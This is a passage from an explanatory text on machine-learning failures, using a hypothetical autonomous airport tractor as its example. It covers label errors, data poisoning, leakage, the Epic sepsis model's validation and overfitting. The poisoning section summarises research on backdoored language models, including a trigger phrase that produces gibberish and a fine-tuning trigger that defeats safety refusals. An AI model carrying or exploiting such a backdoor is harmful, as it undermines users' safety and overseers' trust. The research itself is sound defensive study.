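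| Dataset | Missing boxes, loose rule | Missing boxes, strict rule | Misplaced boxes, strict rule | Wrong class, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 2026 paper's conclusion that missing boxes are the main source of label errors in all four datasets holds only under the loose rule. Under the strict rule, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Most of the missing boxes belong to small or doubtful objects, and in KITTI many lie in the "don't care" areas, which the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. How much this matters depends on the vehicle: a worker 30 pixels high may be too far away to matter for a slow baggage tractor, but a car on a motorway might already need to brake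 for him. Experts who checked a sample of KITTI images found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones still missed 11.6%.

The new labels changed the detectors' scores substantially. The usual score, average precision, reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, with a maximum of 100. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 with the original labels to 27.3 with the new ones, and two other detectors fine-tuned on the dataset fell to a similar level. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes the names of objects as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This suggests that much of the fine-tuned detectors' advantage came from learning what KITTI's annotators leave out. Some of those omissions followed a deliberate convention, so the drop overstates the effect of labeling mistakes, but the mechanism is the same as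 with the ponchos.

Software finds only some of these errors. The 2025 audit could find a missing label only where an object detector had reported something, and its two detectors covered 186 and 260 of 330 known errors. Under looser rules, as many as 66% went unnoticed. A year later, Penquitt and colleagues compared several error-finding methods on all four datasets. The simplest method worked best. It checks every object that the detector reports but the labels lack, starting with the most confident reports. At its best setting on KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the objects it flagged were real errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. The more elaborate methods did worse, although some had performed well in earlier studies where researchers planted artificial errors.

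Careless label correction can make a dataset worse. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. Their cheapest procedure, which asked 11 people only whether the object was a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. If a maker says it has already cleaned the labels, an evaluator should therefore find out how. Looking for bounding boxes that should not exist is also worthwhile. *AutoVDC* (2025), a paper on an automatic cleaning tool, lists 39 genuine errors in KITTI test data, including boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera behind other objects.

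### Poisoning

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. In its crudest form, indiscriminate poisoning, an attacker tries to make the model worse at everything, for example by swapping labels at random. A test with clean labels will usually reveal this. A targeted attack makes the model wrong about one subject. For example, a dishonest annotator might leave out the boxes around workers in one airline's uniform. A test would reveal this only if it included enough of those workers with correct labels.

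The attacker can also hide the bad behaviour behind a trigger, called a backdoor. For the tractor, the attacker might add images of workers next to a yellow sticker, with no boxes drawn around them. If the attack succeeds, the detector finds people as well as before, except when the sticker is in view. Ordinary tests won't expose the backdoor, because testers have no reason to put yellow stickers on the apron.

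Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks as a share of the training data, which implied that poisoning a larger model would take proportionally more material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Training text generally grew with model size, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

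The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, the team had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. An attacker therefore needs no more material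 for the larger model and has more places to plant it, because the training set is larger.

A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its results on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

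The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison a finished commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives realistic safety training later. In another of their experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more examples. The number does not carry over to images, so we cannot conclude that 250 bad images would be enough to compromise the tractor.

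The attacker also needs access to the data. This is fairly easy for language models, because much of their training text comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. The tractor's maker takes its own photographs, so an attacker would more likely go through a contractor who labels them, a route that researchers have studied less. Searching the data for the unwanted behaviour may not be a sufficient defence. Souly and colleagues also describe work in which Bouaziz and colleagues made models learn chosen responses that never appeared in the training text.

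A medical study shows that poisoning can do harm without gibberish or harmful commands. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training set for language models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet. The hospital group NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* adds that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, and warns against relying mainly on benchmark scores to show safety.

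If the results of Souly and colleagues also apply to medical falsehoods, the number of false documents is a better guide to the danger than their 0.001% share of the total. The word "significantly" doesn't specify how often a corrupted model gives a harmful answer. Because the attack was simulated, the study cannot establish how common such attacks are. But people also post false medical claims online that they sincerely believe, and a model trained on those claims can learn the same wrong answers. An evaluator who finds the bad documents may therefore be able to explain a failure without knowing whether anyone intended it.

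### Signs in operation

Some kinds of corruption leave a recognisable pattern. The table lists what operators and maintenance crews might notice.

| Corruption | Signs in use |
|---|---|
| Random label errors | Scattered mistakes with nothing in common; if the test labels have the same errors, the detector does better on the apron than in the test |
| Systematic label errors | The same mistake about one kind of person or object, on every vehicle with that model, often with high confidence |
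| Wrong units or mismatched records | Errors of a constant size or ratio, such as boxes that always sit to one side of the person |
| Interrupted transfer | One vehicle behaves differently from others that should have the same version, starting with an update |
| Silent hardware error in training | No typical pattern; the fault may disappear when engineers retrain on other machines with the same data |
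| Indiscriminate poisoning | A general decline after new data came in |
| Targeted poisoning | Repeated mistakes about one subject, as with systematic label errors, but perhaps to somebody's advantage |
| Poisoning with a trigger | Normal behaviour until a particular object, phrase or pattern appears, then the same failure almost every time |

A detector that keeps missing workers in ponchos may have learned from wrong labels, or its training images may not have included ponchos. If it classifies the workers as cargo with high confidence, wrong labels are more likely, but models can also be confidently wrong about things missing from their training data. The quickest check is to look for ponchos in the training images and read their labels. With a large dataset, engineers can narrow the search by estimating which training examples most influenced the wrong answer.

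A backdoor is hard to recognise because its trigger may appear so rarely that each failure looks like an isolated accident. It is also easy to confuse with an attack on a detector trained on clean data. If a detector misses workers whenever a certain sticker is in view, an attacker may have poisoned the training data or may have designed the sticker to exploit an existing weakness. Retraining without the suspicious images helps to distinguish the two. If the new detector finds the workers despite the sticker, that suggests poisoning, particularly if several retrained detectors do the same.

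## Validation errors

A validation error is a mistake in checking data, a model or a finished system that makes it seem more fit for use than it is. The harm comes from the decisions people base on it. If the tractor's maker promises a miss rate of 2% and the true rate is 6%, the airport may let the tractor drive at 15 km/h among pedestrians or give the safety operator paperwork to do during the drive.

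### Three meanings of "validation"

A maker who says that the detector "passed validation" could mean any of three different checks.

In Nagy and Miller's table of causes, validation means checking the data. A program might confirm that every bounding box lies inside its image and has a permitted label. It would still pass an image in which a crouching worker has no box, because it checks only the boxes that exist. A reviewer can also miss errors by checking too few images. If one image in 1,000 is missing a box, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of the bad ones.

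In machine learning, "validation" usually means measuring a model's performance on examples held out from training. Engineers also use "validation set" for the examples that help them choose between versions of a model, rather than those used for the final test. Validation goes wrong when the held-out examples differ from the data the model receives in use, or when the score leaves out dangerous mistakes.

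Safety engineers use "validation" in a broader sense. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) distinguish verification, which checks a system's behaviour against its specification, from validation, which aims to establish that the specification captures what the people concerned want. They point out that a trained model has no explicit specification, so it is unclear what either check should compare it with.

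The tractor can fail in this broader sense even with an excellent detector. Suppose the detector finds 99 workers in 100 but takes half a second. At 15 km/h, the tractor travels about two metres in that time, before the brakes begin to act. Accuracy tests on stored images won't reveal this problem. The National Academies observe that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation, and usually only for accuracy. They see major gaps in the science and practice of testing the systems that use those models.

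### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the test or the inputs contain information that will not be available in use, which inflates the measured performance. Suppose the tractor's camera takes ten images a second, and an engineer shuffles the images and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Each test image has neighbours taken a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that both are also in the test set is 20% of 20%, or 4%, so about 96% of the test images have a near-copy in the training set, with the same worker in the same pose in front of the same aircraft.

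In this test the detector misses 40 of 2,000 workers, or 2%. When the maker records new workers on new days, the same detector misses 120 of 2,000, or 6%. The first test measures how well the detector recognises scenes it was trained on.

The remedy is to split the data by recording, so that all images from one drive go into the same set. How large the unit of the split must be depends on the claim being made about the detector. If the same people work on the apron every day in the same jackets, a split by day still tests the detector on workers it saw in training. That may be acceptable for a tractor that will stay at this airport, but a maker who wants to sell it to other airports should keep all images from at least one airport out of training.

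Information can also leak through the inputs. Suppose a dashboard light reflects in the camera's glass whenever the driver brakes. The maker collected the images while people were driving, and people brake for workers, so the detector can learn to report a worker whenever the light is on. It will do well on any image from a manual drive, however carefully the engineers split the recordings. When the tractor drives itself, the light comes on only after the detector has reported somebody, so it can't help the detector find workers.

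Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups: test data that researchers did not keep cleanly separate from the training data, inputs that the model should not have had, and test data from a different distribution than the one the claim concerns. They collected reviews in which researchers had found such errors and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The 2023 journal version gives a count of 294. Their running list at Princeton, updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields.

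The total has grown to 648 affected papers because the list now includes more reviews. For two of the older reviews, it counts fewer affected papers than the preprint did: 16 instead of 62 in radiology, and 22 instead of 30 in computer security. Almost a quarter of the total comes from a single review of legal research, which found errors in 156 of 171 papers. The total doesn't measure how common leakage is, because the list contains only reviews that found problems, and it covers scientific claims rather than products. It does show that specialists can miss leakage. AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions an oncology paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anybody found the leakage in it.

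Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several teams had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One team had estimated missing values from the training and test records together, which leaked information about the test set into the training set. Another had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. An evaluator therefore needs the code that split and prepared the data, and a list of every input and when it becomes available.

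### Samples, scores and averages

A test set can be free of near-copies and still contain a different mix of cases from the one found in use. The detector in the earlier example missed 2% of workers overall but 15% on rainy nights, which made up 5% of the test images with workers. At an airport where rainy nights make up 30% of encounters with workers, the same detector would miss about 5.4% of them, even if every figure in the test report were correct.

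Kroll and Berzins describe a targeting system that engineers test on land in a temperate climate and the Navy then uses at sea near a desert, where dust clouds are common. Engineers also have hardly any real cases of some events to test on. For a system that looks for periscopes, they will have many pictures of empty sea but few of enemy submarines. They can add simulated periscopes to the tests, but nobody can be sure that these resemble the ones that will appear in a war.

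Test cases taken from the same source as the training data can also share its peculiarities. Kroll and Berzins discuss studies in which researchers claimed to recognise criminals by their faces. The pictures of criminals were often mugshots, while the others came from natural settings or the internet, so a model could separate the two groups by pose, clothing or background. Kroll and Berzins class this as overfitting, but a held-out test would not reveal it if the test pictures came from the same two sources.

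Even when a test includes the right cases, its score may not reflect the mistake that matters. If one image in 100 shows a worker in the tractor's path, a detector that never reports anybody is right on 99% of images. The share of images with a worker in which the detector misses him is a better measure, but it can also mislead. If a detector misses the worker in every tenth image, the tractor will still brake, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. A detector that misses him for two seconds at a stretch may have the same miss rate, yet the tractor may hit him. The maker should therefore count encounters in which the tractor failed to brake in time.

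Averages are also misleading when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the maker tests an old and a new version of the detector on different sets of images, with 2,000 workers in each set.

| Version | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 110 of 2,000 (5.5%) |
| New | 38 of 1,900 (2%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 53 of 2,000 (2.7%) |

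The new version has a higher miss rate than the old one both by day and at night, but its overall miss rate is half as high because most of its test images were taken in daytime. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a university that appeared to admit women at a lower rate than men, although each department had admitted women at a higher rate. Breaking the results down by group exposes the problem, but no program can reliably choose the groups, so a person has to know which conditions matter on an apron, such as night, rain and ponchos.

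Changing the system after a good test can also invalidate the result. If the airport raises the braking threshold to avoid unnecessary stops, the old miss rate no longer applies. Retraining also requires rechecking individual cases, even if the average improves. Suppose that in a test with 2,000 workers, the old version missed 40 and the retrained version misses 30 of the same workers. If only 20 workers were missed by both, the new version misses ten whom the old one found. Those ten may all be in one posture that had been safe for years, and this would not be visible in the better average.

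### How little a clean test proves

Suppose the maker avoids all these mistakes and the tractor brakes correctly in every one of n encounters with a worker. If the true chance of failure in each encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A failure rate is hard to reconcile with the result if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. To find the limit, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

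p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n encounters produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean encounters, the maker can claim only that the tractor fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The real rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630, and the maker would then need a total of about 4,700 encounters, with no further failure, to restore the bound of 1 in 1,000.

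The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure. Video can easily violate the first assumption. If 3,000 images come from 60 encounters, the effective number of trials is closer to 60 than 3,000, and the bound is 5%. Missing labels in the test set violate the last assumption.

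Ruling out rare hazards takes an impractical number of test encounters. A claim of less than one in a million, the usual meaning of "improbable" in the military safety standard, needs 3 million encounters without a failure. An airport with 50 tractors, each of which meets a worker 20 times a day, would take just over eight years to collect them, and its workers would be exposed to the hazard throughout. Strictly, the count also restarts with every retraining, unless the maker can show that the change could not have made anything worse.

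Engineers can learn more from each test by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose they stage 300 encounters with a crouching dummy and the tractor stops every time. This supports a failure rate below 1% for crouching workers. If records also show that at most one encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching worker, accidents of this kind should happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters. This approach requires two more assumptions, that the detector responds to the dummy as it would to a person and that the records apply to the next airport. It also leaves untested any situation that nobody thought to stage.

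Kroll and Berzins recommend similar tests for severe but rare events, because long service without trouble is weak evidence about conditions that have hardly ever occurred. They warn that people who get away with small departures from safe operation come to accept them. They also suggest stating the assumptions behind a safety claim and monitoring them in use. For example, the tractor's maker could limit its safety claim to rain no heavier than in the tests and have the tractor stop when a sensor measures heavier rain.

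### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of disputed validation involves the Epic Sepsis Model, used in American hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the sum into a risk score. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

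Epic told customers that its sepsis prediction model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time researchers published what they called its first independent validation.

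In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. When the alert threshold was set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis stays, or 67% of all stays with sepsis. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

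The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Jercich describes them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, so the model must have flagged a higher share of the missed patients.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital should do. It also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of missed patients. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, although finding each one took about 38 alerts. Epic's director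 of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that, by Epic's own analysis, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a common checklist for sepsis, and was also more sensitive. A hospital that would otherwise use the checklist could reasonably prefer the model even with an AUROC of 0.63.

Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the study, explained the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and his team's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis patients by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official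 ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not dispute Epic's calculations, but he thought only his team's measure was useful to a hospital.

A later study at Michigan tested the timing directly. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers took the model's scores for 77,000 adults and changed only the moment up to which they counted them:

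| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. A model that uses these orders as inputs can score well by repeating the doctors' suspicion, much as the tractor's detector could repeat the driver's braking. Sepsis is also harder for anyone to predict early, before patients become visibly sicker, which explains part of the drop. But a warning is useful only if it comes early, and the model did little better than chance before the blood culture.

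### Was the model or the record at fault?

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames the hospital's records instead. He writes that Michigan's data were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with laboratory values and vital signs entered late or in fields that the model could not read. On his account, the model processed bad data correctly, and a doctor with the same records would have done no better.

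The evidence fits the Michigan researchers' explanation better. The model reached 0.87 on Michigan's records when late scores counted, which is above the top of Epic's range. It should have done badly throughout if unreadable records had been the main problem. Santoro may still be right that gaps in the records made matters worse. That would not excuse the validation, because the model has to work with a hospital's ordinary records, including their delays. An evaluator could then find fault with both the operating data and the test that did not allow for it.

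Results from other hospitals suggest that the model's performance depends heavily on local conditions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model performed worst at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a wider range for external tests of the model, from 0.47 to 0.83.

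Patel and colleagues combined the external studies of several Epic tools and compared them with the company's figures.

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | External AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool performed almost exactly as Epic had promised, so a developer's own figures are not always too high. The pooled sepsis result also depends on choices about timing. For the 2024 Michigan study, Patel and colleagues used the 0.62 from before patients met the criteria rather than the 0.87, which would have raised the average. Almost all the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average of 0.65 is a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital.

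The definition of the disease can also change a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of a locally trained model, reports that discrimination, precision and warning time all varied substantially with the definition. Epic defended its earlier choice of definition by saying that Sepsis-3, the current international definition, did not exist when it developed its first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before the model's release, so Epic would have had time to test the model against it.

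Performance may also have declined over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the health news site STAT that found a significant drop. Kroll and Berzins suggest that sepsis tools can lose accuracy even within one hospital, perhaps because staff turn over and doctors' habits change.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. They counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. The new model's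 results were close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new model's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

The new model did better than the old one at every site, which is also evidence that the records alone did not cause the problem. But local adjustment may have fitted the new model to the peculiarities of each hospital's records, so the comparison does not fully rule out the records as a cause.

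Despite the high AUROC, staff would still face many false alarms. To find 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital would have to flag four to eight patients for each real case. If staff checked every alert separately, looking for cases that would develop within four hours, they would need 24 to 69 alerts per case. The threshold needed to find 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have found far fewer than 60% of its cases.

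On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model found about 42% of Michigan's cases in time, rather than 60%.

The alerts could also affect which patients were counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required, among other criteria, that clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, making the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. Recorded sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. However, the hospitals already had alerts from the old model, so their earlier rates may have contained the same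 distortion. During the study, staff received only the new model's alerts, so any distortion would also have favoured it over the old one.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original. Nobody knows how many patients the original's errors harmed. The studies measured predictions rather than deaths, and the new version's validation was not designed to measure its effect on patients. Official records are unlikely to provide the answer because, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains, no central reporting is required when a patient gets the wrong care because of faulty AI. Evaluators should therefore not treat a lack of reported incidents or recalls as evidence that a medical model works.

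### Signs in operation

A system with a validation error usually performs worse than promised from the first day of use. If a tractor worked as promised until October and then got worse, the original test may have been sound, and the evaluator should look for a change that nobody tested. People may have failed to look for one earlier because they trusted the old test report.

The airport has to review recordings to find the gap. Suppose a reviewer watches the video of the first 200 encounters and finds that the detector missed 12 workers. At the maker's 2% miss rate, the expected number is four. If that rate were correct and the encounters were independent, 12 or more misses would occur less than once in 1,000 such reviews, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

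The engineers can then return to the old data, split it by recording instead of by image, and train and test again. If the miss rate rises from 2% to about 6%, leakage explains the gap. If it stays at 2%, the images from the airport probably differ from those in the test set, or the tractor's onboard computer prepares images differently than the laboratory does.

Looking for the gap is safer before anyone depends on the system. The maker could run the detector silently while a person drives the tractor, and compare its reports with what the driver saw. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models this way, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts and could not switch them off.

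## Overfitting

A model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that it does clearly worse on fresh examples from the same source. For the tractor, fresh examples are images the maker records on other days at the same airport with the same cameras. If the detector misses 1% of the workers in its training images and 6% in the fresh images, the difference of five percentage points is its generalization gap.

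The test images have to come from the same source as the training images because a detector can also do worse when conditions change. For example, a detector may fail at a snowy airport because none of its training images showed snow, even if it learned all it could from them.

### How a model comes to fit noise

Some patterns in a training set, such as the shape of a person's legs, also hold for new examples. Others, called noise, are accidents of the sample. Suppose several images show an oil stain near the workers. Responding to the stain lowers the average loss on those images, as responding to the legs does, so the detector may learn both, but the stain is useless on new images. Similarly, a detector can match a wrong label only by learning some peculiarity of the mislabeled image.

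Overfitting can happen when people fit a curve to points. Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line, with small random errors. A line has two adjustable values and passes near the points. A polynomial of degree nine has ten adjustable values and can pass through every point exactly, which makes its training error zero. But it usually has to swing up and down between the points, and it predicts new measurements worse than the line does.

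The classical remedy is to limit a model's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit any set of examples, whatever their labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the theory behind this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a class of models has finite capacity and the training set is large enough, the training error is probably close to the true error for every model in the class, so it doesn't matter which one the training procedure picks. But a class can also be too limited. A straight line, for example, underfits points that lie along a curve, however many points there are. As capacity grows, the error on fresh data should therefore fall and then rise, in a U shape.

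Capacity depends on more than the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity, because α can be chosen to make the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any yes-or-no labels on suitably placed points.

### Splitting the field error

The detector's error rate in actual use can be split into three parts:

field error = training error + (fresh-data error − training error) + (field error − fresh-data error)

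Suppose the detector misses 9% of workers at the airport that bought the tractor. With the figures above, this gives

9% = 1% + 5 points + 3 points

The five points are the generalization gap, which measures overfitting, and the three points are the effect of distribution shift, such as different weather or clothing at the new airport. More images from the maker's own airport would probably shrink the generalization gap but might do little to reduce the effect of the shift.

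The equation is always true because the added and subtracted terms cancel, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the three measurements are. If the maker's only test set contained near-copies of training images and gave a miss rate of 2%, the split would be 1% + 1 point + 7 points. The evaluator would then blame the new airport for a problem that was mostly overfitting.

The parts can also offset each other. If workers at the new airport are easier to see, the shift might be −3 points and the field error only 3%. The overfitting would remain and would show up when the tractor moved to a harder site.

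Small samples can make the split meaningless. If the evaluator measures the 6% on 2,000 workers and the 9% on 200, the 95% margin of error on the three-point difference is about four points, so there may be no shift.

Wrong labels can also produce a gap between training and test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that if the best possible model disagrees with a share q of the labels, a model that matches every training label has a gap of at least q. If 5% of the tractor's labels are random errors, a detector that fits them all will have a gap of at least five points, even if its output on every new image is correct. The evaluator should therefore check the test labels before attributing the gap to the model.

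### Perfect scores in training

A training error of zero used to be a standard warning of overfitting. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that it is weak evidence by itself. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained the same networks again with every training label replaced by a random one. With random labels, a network can only memorize individual examples. The table gives some results without weight decay or random cropping, two common ways of limiting overfitting.

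| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Small version of Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |

All three have a perfect training score, but their test results range from fairly good to no better than guessing. Inception could memorise the whole training set, yet it still learned useful patterns when the labels were true. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes.

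Even Inception's good result has a gap of 14 points. Whether that gap is a fault depends on which other models could have been used, as with any but-for test. For example, one detector might miss no workers in training and 4% on fresh images, while another misses 3% in training and 5% on fresh images. The second has the smaller gap, but it would hit more people. A large gap shows that the training score is misleading. To show that overfitting caused the missed workers, an evaluator needs a model that was trained on the same data, fits it less closely, and detects those workers.

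Zhang and colleagues also found that training on randomly cropped copies of the images raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.31%. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, so it did not reflect the improvement.

### Double descent

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on fresh data, which the U-shaped curve does not predict. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a longer curve, called double descent. As capacity grows, the error on fresh data falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

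In one experiment, the team trained a simple network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could combine. With 10,000 features, just enough to fit every image, the network had no predictive ability. With many more, it did better than the best small network.

They explain that with just enough features, there is only one way to fit the examples, and it has to accommodate all the noise. With more features there are many ways, and the training method produces the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. They illustrated this by fitting ten points with 40 features and again with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the second was visibly smoother, and the overall size of its coefficients was about 159, compared with about 695 for the first.

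Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory can account for this if it considers which models the training prefers as well as which it allows. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that increases with the power:

cost = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty pushes the higher coefficients to zero. If the data have a more complicated shape, the polynomial can still use the higher terms. In tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data.

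Wilson also gives a guarantee for such preferences. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of independent training examples. A model that a code chosen in advance can write in C bits has a weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. With a million examples and δ = 5%, a model that fits into 10,000 bits has a true error at most about six points above its training error. For a model that needs ten million bits, the limit is over 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

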